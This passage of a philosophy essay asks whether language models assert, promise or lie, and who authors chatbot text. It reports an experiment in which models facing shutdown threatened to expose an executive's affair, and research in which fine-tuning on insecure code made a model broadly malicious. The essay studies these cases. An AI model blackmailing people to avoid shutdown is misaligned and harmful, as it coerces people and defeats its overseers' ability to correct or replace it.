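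An experiment that Anthropic published in 2025 provides some evidence of that kind. Models from several companies handled the email of an invented firm. They read that an executive planned to shut them down and that he was having an affair, and in many runs they wrote to him threatening to expose it. A threat fits Grice's account well because it works only if the victim recognises what the sender means to do. However, the experimenters had left blackmail as an obvious move, and the models may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. Researchers could test this by checking whether a model still writes the threat after learning that the executive never reads his email.

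The argument's failure would not show that models perform speech acts. Tiehen accepts that the fourth step is open to dispute. On the belief account, a speaker might express a belief without having any concept of belief.

### Moves in a game

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, is much more generous about belief but reaches a similar verdict on assertion. He adopts Dennett's kind of interpretationism because it gives models their best chance. When he asked ChatGPT where Balzac was married, it named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked where the bride was that day, and where Sally should go if she wanted to see the town where Balzac, her favourite author, was married. The answers fitted, and Frankish thinks that nobody could have predicted them without crediting the model with a belief about the wedding. (In another trial it put the wedding in Paris.)

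But he sees no reason to think it wants to inform anyone. People want to communicate because they are social animals who need one another's help, and a language model has no needs.

Frankish explains why a language model writes anything by comparing it to a chess computer, whose moves make sense if we suppose that it wants to play chess. A language model, he suggests, wants to play the chat game. The game has one player, who receives text from an unknown source and has to produce replies that are cooperative by human standards, which means informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A user can change the rules by asking for fiction or verse. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is a good move in this game. Frankish thinks making such moves is the only illocutionary act a model performs, so in his view it never asserts, advises or warns.

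Frankish's appeal to needs is less decisive than it seems. A chess computer doesn't need to play chess, but he still says it wants to because that predicts its moves. If a system can want to play without needing to, it might also want to inform without needing to. Parsimony is his better reason, since one desire predicts the text as well as many would.

It is hard to think of a conversation that would distinguish a desire to inform the user from a desire to play the chat game well. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Spain and explains that her faulty screen swaps the words "Madrid" and "Barcelona". Someone who wanted her to know the capital would write "Barcelona", which her screen would show as "Madrid". A skilled player of the chat game would also write "Barcelona", because that is the cooperative reply.

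Frankish points out that the chat game could also explain most of what people say. We ascribe richer desires to people because what they say fits with the other things they do. That fairly distinguished people from a chatbot in 2024, but a language agent may write "I've booked you on the 9.15 to Madrid" after booking the seat. If it then finds that the ticket has not arrived and sends it again, a desire to make good conversation no longer explains everything it does.

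### Toddlers

A toddler who is asked what she did today says "Zoo!", and her parents gather that she went to the zoo. It is unclear whether she has asserted this, because she may only half understand the word and has little idea of what her parents know. Williams and Bayne call what she does proto-assertion, which is to assertion roughly what toddling is to walking. They think chatbots do it too.

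Williams and Bayne argue that most objections to chatbot assertion show only that a chatbot partly meets some requirement for asserting. It may grasp some concepts incompletely, as a blind person partly grasps "red". It has states somewhat like beliefs and may also have states somewhat like intentions. Eric Todd and colleagues found compact internal states in language models that represent a task, such as naming a country's capital. They could make a model start or stop performing the task by inserting or disrupting one of these states. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object that nobody can promise or assert to some degree. Williams and Bayne find it more plausible that children acquire the ability to do so gradually than all at once.

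This is persuasive about children, but "proto-assertion" covers very different cases. A toddler wants many things and knows very little, while a chatbot has much more knowledge than desire. Williams and Bayne acknowledge that the two differ. Someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot's word still has to ask which ingredients of assertion the chatbot lacks. Tiehen suggests making the category more definite by defining a proto-assertion as the expression of a belief without any intention about the audience.

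### Bullshit and lies

A harsher view is that language models produce bullshit. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word for speech that is indifferent to the truth. Unlike a liar, who has to track the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter says whatever serves his purpose, true or not. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that this describes a language model's errors better than "hallucination" does, since a model that invents a reference has not misperceived anything.

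"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes two forms of bullshit. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to truth. Hard bullshit also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, as when a student who has not opened a novel writes two pages on its themes. The paper states confidently that ChatGPT produces the soft form. Whether it also produces the hard form depends on whether it has intentions, or whether being designed to sound like someone who cares about the truth is close enough to having them.

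The definition of soft bullshit seems too broad. A thermometer doesn't care about the truth either, but nobody calls its readings bullshit, because its makers built it so that the readings depend on the temperature. For a model, too, it matters whether something similar makes its text depend on the facts. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that pretraining alone does not give a model's sentences the function of describing the world, but that further training for correctness may. A model trained this way is more like the thermometer than the student.

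But training also rewards replies that merely please. The quotations that ChatGPT invented and attributed to Amanda Guinzburg's essays are much like the student's two pages, while "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is not. The charge of bullshit therefore fits particular replies better than everything a model writes.

Lying requires more than bullshit does. On the usual view, a liar asserts something he believes is false. The MASK benchmark, which compares what models write under pressure with their neutral answers, tests at most for the belief. If a model can't assert, it can't, strictly speaking, lie, though it may mislead its users just as badly. Frankish would presumably say that a model which gives a false figure in a press statement has made a move in the game, and perhaps a good one, since the user asked for a flattering statement.

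### What a model could lose

A promise commits the speaker to doing something later. Austin held that someone who promises without meaning to keep his word has made an insincere promise, as a liar makes an insincere assertion. A chatbot with no calendar and no memory may write, "I'll remind you about your train tomorrow," but it has no means of doing so. "I'll use British spelling from now on" is a better candidate for a promise, because the model can do this for the rest of the conversation, and the user can point out what it said if "color" appears.

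When a chatbot doesn't do what it said it would, a user who complains may be holding it to a promise or only complaining about a faulty product. Butlin and Viebahn think that a speaker can assert only if others can sanction it. As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, others must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users do keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make it sensitive to their verdicts. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that a bad reputation is bad for a chatbot.

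They support the last condition with another thermometer, which has a button that users press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its own loss of credibility, yet it asserts nothing. Williams and Bayne reply that it also can't explain or defend its readings, and that if engineers added these abilities, we would be less sure that it asserts nothing. That is true, but it doesn't show that the last condition is unnecessary, since our doubt might arise only because the improved thermometer would seem to care.

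Most chatbots can't remember a loss of face from one conversation to the next, even if they could suffer one. In an example from the essay *beyond bullshit*, a user began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by writing that an answer from the other day had been wrong and had cost him $130. Copilot said it was really sorry and wanted to "help make things right". Nothing in the conversation showed that the earlier answer existed, so the apology acknowledged nothing. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* objects to machine-written text on the related grounds that people who assert something in public should stake some of their reputation on it.

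If raters mark down a false answer, training changes the model's weights and makes it less likely to repeat the answer, but doesn't hold the model to what it said. Likewise, if surgeons cured a man of lying by operating on him while he was asleep, they would reform him without holding him to anything he had said. Training also usually produces a later version of the model than the one that gave the answer.

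Memory helps more, because some products keep notes between conversations. If a note recorded that the model had told a user "Barcelona" and that she lost a quiz as a result, a later apology could be about a real mistake. But the note would not give the model a stake in being believed. A man with severe amnesia, who forgets every conversation within minutes, does have that stake. He keeps no record of what he said, but he can still tell his neighbours things, and it is bad for him if they stop believing him, even if he never learns why.

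Butlin and Viebahn suggest that to have a stake, a model would probably have to be conscious or to care about something in itself or its surroundings. The second possibility does not obviously require feelings. If an agent had a long-term goal that it could reach only if people kept giving it work, and they gave it less after every false report, losing credibility would set back its goal. Whether this would be bad for the agent, or only for the goal, is the old dispute over whether a thermostat wants warmth.

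Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks that no test of a model's abilities could settle whether it makes commitments. In his view, being committed means holding a position in a practice where others can challenge you, penalise you and withdraw your standing, and at present only people hold such a position. He leaves open whether future institutions could give one to machines. Such a position would not be enough, though, if its holder had nothing at stake. A court could license a thermometer and revoke the licence after a bad reading, but the thermometer would not have asserted anything.

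If a shop's chatbot writes "I promise you a refund", the promise is to a particular customer, and she may care more about who owes her the refund. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we can't always close the gap in responsibility by treating the chatbot as somebody's proxy. He concludes that either these machines don't really speak or we must broaden our notion of responsibility to include them. The standard example of a proxy, from Philip Nickel, is an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. When she asks for it, the request is his. But the father had decided to buy flour, whereas a chatbot can promise a customer a refund that nobody at the shop decided to offer her.

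## What the author of the text would be

If a shop's chatbot promises a customer a refund, she needs to know who made the promise. To tell her, we would have to identify what wrote it. The same question arises when a chatbot writes "Madrid is the capital of Spain." There are at least six candidates: the trained network, the conversation it is running, the character called the assistant, the company, the user, and the people whose writing the network learned from.

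The agent that produces a text need not be its author. A secretary who writes a letter from her employer's notes acts on purpose and chooses many of the words, but the employer is the author.

It is a problem for several of the candidates that one network can produce contradictory statements in a single conversation. Suppose a user asks for a short radio play, and the model writes one in which Inés says that Madrid is the capital of Spain and Pablo insists that it is Barcelona.

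### The network and the conversation

If a language model has lasting beliefs, the trained network is the obvious place for them, because the same weights connect Spain with Madrid in every conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report three reasons David Chalmers gives against choosing the network. It is an abstract function that could exist without anybody running it, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits everything it writes.

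We can meet the first objection by considering only networks that somebody is running. The second rules out passing states, such as a plan to end a line with "rabbit", but not lasting beliefs. The third is more serious, because if the network believes whatever it writes, the play commits it to both answers, Madrid and Barcelona. A human playwright avoids this problem because she has her own opinion about Spain, which her characters need not share. The network could avoid it in the same way only if it had opinions apart from those of its characters.

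The hardware is a worse candidate. A server in New York may process one message of a conversation and a server in Texas the next, and each handles many other conversations at the same time.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities, each tied to the memory of a particular conversation. An online shopping basket is similar, since computers in several places may keep track of it, but it is still one basket with definite contents. Chalmers calls these entities quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, meaning roughly that we can interpret their behaviour as if they had beliefs and desires. This leaves open whether the beliefs are real. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) criticises him for concentrating on mechanics and leaving out experience. That would be a serious omission in a theory of consciousness,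 but we can ask which thing would hold a belief about Madrid without first deciding whether it feels anything.

Sometimes a company's software switches to a different model mid-conversation. On Chalmers's view, the same entity carries on. Beckmann and Butlin think a new one takes over, because the second model cannot use the first one's activations and has to reprocess the whole transcript with its own weights. If the switch came after "His hunger", the first model's plan to write "rabbit" would be lost, and the second might end the line with "habit". When the same model moves to another server, it also has to reprocess the transcript, but its activations end up almost identical.

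The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing persists through a conversation except the transcript, so the companion we seem to be talking to is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries far more than the words. In one version of Llama 3, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on

8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

separate links to earlier positions, from 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers. The number of links matters less than what they carry, which can include a plan. Birch could answer that the same network can rebuild all of this from the transcript. But it can do so only because its weights are the same, and a person who wakes up each morning with the same memories also relies on a brain that has kept its structure overnight.

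How long the author has to last depends on the attitude in question. A plan for a rhyme lasts for one line. A promise to use British spelling has to last for the rest of the conversation, while a belief about Madrid could last as long as the weights do. So the network might hold the belief while the conversation holds the intention, and perhaps nothing holds both. Treating the conversation as the author doesn't separate the characters in the play either, since Inés and Pablo speak in the same conversation.

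### The part the network plays

Inés and Pablo are each consistent about Spain, which makes a character seem a better candidate for the author than the network or the conversation. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that the assistant is a character too. Text that the user never sees describes a helpful, knowledgeable assistant, and the network continues the conversation as such a person would. If the user asks for the capital of France, the best way to stay in character is to answer "Paris". On this view, the network plays a character who believes the answer but does not believe it itself.

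They add that the network is more like an improviser than an actor with a script, because it never settles on one exact character. They illustrate this with twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, gives up, and is told that the object was a violin. If she regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a cello, which also fits all the earlier answers. The chatbot had not chosen an object at the start. Similarly, many slightly different assistants could have given the replies so far, and each new reply rules some of them out.

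The role-play view also accounts for mistakes. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may write that France are the champions, as a well-informed person in 2018 would have said. If we generate the reply repeatedly and it hardly varies, the network is playing someone who is honestly mistaken, whereas wide variation means it is making things up.

Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a base model has no voice of its own and that "it is role-play all the way down". They were writing about models that had only been pretrained, and they said the effect of later training was unclear. They also acknowledge that the game of twenty questions has a different result if the model can write the object down in hidden working text.

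Later evidence suggests that training makes some characters much more stable than an improviser's. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The resulting model gave malicious answers to half of a set of questions unrelated to code, whereas models trained on secure code gave none. Other researchers traced such effects to directions in the activations that correspond to traits such as malice. Increasing the activations along the direction for malice makes a model malicious in general, and decreasing them suppresses the malice. The training on insecure code had apparently brought out a character that the network could already produce.

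Even the states that look most like attitudes can change with the character. One group found a direction that tracks how much a model prefers a task. In the ordinary assistant, its value is high for creative writing and low for writing a fraudulent email, but in a malicious character it is high for the email. Another group found that a direction marking claims as true or false also depends on the character. If that holds generally, a truth probe measures what the current character accepts, and there may be no further fact about what the network thinks.

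Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the idea that a mind in a language model is partly picked out by its persona, a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that we can recognise when it appears again. The assistant is a persona in this sense, but Pablo, who exists for only a few lines of a radio play, probably is not.

### Somebody's beliefs or a story's

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe, in which the chatbot's words have meaning only within the fiction. On this view, the assistant believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain in the way that Sherlock Holmes believes a footprint belongs to the murderer. Holmes has that belief in the story, but nobody actually has it.

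Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that the assistant's beliefs are real. They begin with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. We can predict the game from the beliefs and desires of the queen and the bard, but we can predict it just as well from those of Roberta and Callum, who want to keep the pretence going. Since these two minds explain the game as well as four would, and also explain what happens when Callum breaks off to complain about the rules, the queen has no mind of her own.

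Keeling and Street argue that the model behind a chatbot is not an author inventing a character. Several models may contribute to one conversation, and when a model is not playing the assistant, attributing beliefs and desires to it often doesn't help us predict its text. The user isn't inventing the character either. The stranded man in the film *Cast Away* does invent one when he befriends a volleyball called Wilson. The ball moves only when pushed, and two castaways who tried to work out its opinions would have no reason to agree. By contrast, two users who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can ask it and find out. Keeling and Street conclude that the best explanation of the conversation includes the character's mind, at least if interpretationism is true.

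This argument proves too much, because it would also give Sherlock Holmes a mind. If a network with no mind of its own wrote a new Holmes story, we could predict what Holmes would do next far more easily from his beliefs than from the network's arithmetic, and there would be no author whose mind explained the story instead. Keeling and Street set fictional characters aside as a different kind of thing, but a user can turn Pablo from a character in a play into a conversation partner by typing, "Pablo, are you sure?" It is hard to believe that this creates a mind.

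A better test is whether the belief has effects outside the story. Pablo's ticket to the capital exists only in the story, but if a language agent playing the assistant buys a ticket to Madrid, the user can get on the train. Shanahan and colleagues saw that once a system can send email or spend money, the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". An actor who plays a poisoner still has his own beliefs about what is in the glass, and he relies on those when deciding whether to drink from it. If the assistant's beliefs determine everything the system does, the system has no separate beliefs of its own, so the assistant's beliefs are not a pretence.

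That makes "pretence" a poor description of the assistant, but it doesn't prove that the assistant's states are beliefs. A representationalist would still want to find the beliefs inside the network and see how they affect its output.

### Thinking an author's thoughts

Block's device for computing what you would say raises a related doubt. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting what authors wrote next, but predicting a person's words does not seem to require having the same thoughts.

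Whether a predictor shares the thoughts of the person it predicts depends on how it makes the prediction. A chess player can predict her opponent's next move by consulting a theory of how he plays, or by imagining the board from his side and asking what she would do there. If she imagines his side, she briefly has thoughts much like his, except that they end in a prediction instead of a move. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a model's characters share most of the network's machinery and differ in only a few directions. If so, the network may work more like the player who imagines her opponent's side, using the character's premises directly without a theory about the character. Block's main reason for denying that his device had your thoughts was that it needed such a theory.

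Some of these predictions also determine what a language model writes. The network computes the same kind of next-token probabilities throughout the conversation, including while it processes the user's message, but the software uses only those for the assistant's turn to choose what to write.

Predicting an author's words might therefore be one way for a network to have thoughts like the author's, but it would not make the network that author. If a network correctly predicts the end of a letter from a man who thinks Barcelona is the capital of Spain, he is still the one who wrote the letter and made the mistake.

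### The company, the user and the crowd

The remaining candidates are people or groups of people. Nobody doubts that these people have attitudes, but it is hard to find the right ones.

The company's staff believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and they intended the chatbot to give correct answers. But nobody there intended this sentence or thought about Inés and Pablo. *Authorship and ChatGPT* (van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker, 2024) compares a company like OpenAI with a publisher, which is responsible for making a book possible but does not have to answer for each statement in it. The company can be to blame for a reply without being its author, just as parents may have to apologise for a rude remark made by their small child.

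The user intended to find out the capital of Spain. She could not have given the answer herself, so she is only its first reader, not its author. But she can become the author of a text she did not write by adopting it. Van Woudenberg and colleagues imagine a snail that leaves a trail in the sand in the shape of "I love you". You would take it for a declaration of love only if your partner then wrote underneath, "Really! —Elizabeth". In the same way, someone who reads a chatbot's paragraph, agrees with it and sends it under her own name makes it hers. She can adopt the play too, since a playwright need not agree with her characters.

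The remaining candidate for author is the crowd of people whose writing the network learned from. Many of them believed that Madrid is the capital of Spain and meant to tell their readers so. Van Woudenberg and colleagues suggest treating ChatGPT's claims as roughly what people who write about the subject tend to say. Soos and Haroutunian (2023), in *On the Question of Authorship in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, argue that language models erode the supposedly firm boundaries between works and between creators.

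On this approach, a language model is a social technology that passes on people's intelligence but has none of its own. *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) develops a version in which models are technologies like libraries, printing presses and photocopiers.

The approach suits the answer about Madrid well, but it fits less well when the text contains something new. Lederman and Mahowald think it fails for new names. Suppose a user describes an unnamed hill behind her house, and the model calls it Larkrise and suggests a path up Larkrise. Nobody in the crowd used that name for that hill. The user might give the name its reference by accepting it, but the model used it before she read it. If the model has beliefs and intentions, we can explain the name as we would if a friend had suggested it.

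The crowd is also a poor author because it has no single view. It includes people who think that Barcelona is the capital, as well as people who wrote plays about such people. Something has to select from all this material, and the trained network selected "Madrid".

### No author, or a very simple agent

Van Woudenberg and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's text has no author unless somebody adopts it. They hold that an author writes intentionally, knows what she is writing about, produces a text that is about something, and uses her own words. ChatGPT meets only the third of these conditions. We also use the idea of an author to decide whom to ask for an explanation, whom to praise or blame, how seriously to take a text, and who should pay or be paid for it. They argue that ChatGPT can play no part in any of this.

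They argue that ChatGPT has no attitudes because word statistics explain its output without any mention of belief, but this argument fails here as it did for Searle's robot. They also cite ChatGPT's own denial that it has beliefs, which is poor evidence. Their argument about responsibility is stronger because it would hold even if ChatGPT turned out to have a belief about Madrid. If a teacher finds that Alice's essay came from ChatGPT, she can ask ChatGPT to justify the third paragraph and will probably get a good justification. She still can't hold ChatGPT to what it wrote, for the same reasons that it is doubtful whether a model can assert anything.

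Luciano Floridi, whom they discuss, takes a position in between. He denies that ChatGPT thinks or understands but credits it with a new form of agency that does not require intelligence. This view has some merit. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is acting, unlike a grain of sand drifting in the same water, and we can say this without supposing that the bacterium has a concept of sugar. A language agent that finds that a train is full and books the next one has at least as much agency as the bacterium and is rather more flexible.

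Van Woudenberg and colleagues object that ChatGPT lacks spontaneity because it acts only when prompted, but a waiter who speaks only when spoken to is still an agent. Their better objection is that agency this simple has little to do with authorship. A dog can fetch a newspaper on purpose without being an author. If an agent of this minimal kind produced the answer about Madrid, the best candidate is the assistant as it runs in one conversation, since that is where the goals and plans would be. Whether it says anything by the sentences it produces would remain open.

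### How publishers and copyright law decide

Editors and courts had to act before philosophers settled this question. Publishers had to make rules early in 2023, after several papers had listed ChatGPT as an author. Researchers who had earlier submitted a paper written by GPT-3 struggled to provide a telephone number for the model as its author, and they asked it whether it had any conflicts of interest.

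Most authorship rules exclude chatbots. Social Science Space (2023) quotes the publisher SAGE, which decided that chatbots are tools and cannot meet the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. These require an author to contribute substantially to the work, help draft or revise it, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for it. The committee now tells journals not to list chatbots as authors, because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy and integrity, and asks authors to disclose how they used them. Failing this test does not show that a writer lacks intentions, since a scientist who designed the study and wrote every word would also fail it if she refused to answer for the results.

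Authorship in copyright law depends mainly on whether a human being created the work. The blog post *‘I did write that text’* reports a consensus that an AI cannot own the copyright in what it produces. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US federal appeals court ruled that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. The US Copyright Office said in the same year that typing prompts does not usually give a person enough control over the output to make her its author, though she can have copyright in what she adds or in how she arranges it. If a computer generates a work with no human author, Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 instead treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as its author.

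American copyright rules on authorship do not test for intentionality. The Copyright Office will not register a photograph taken by a monkey, although a monkey has wants and may well have pressed the button on purpose. The law also treats an employer as the author of what its staff write as part of their jobs, even if no manager has read it.
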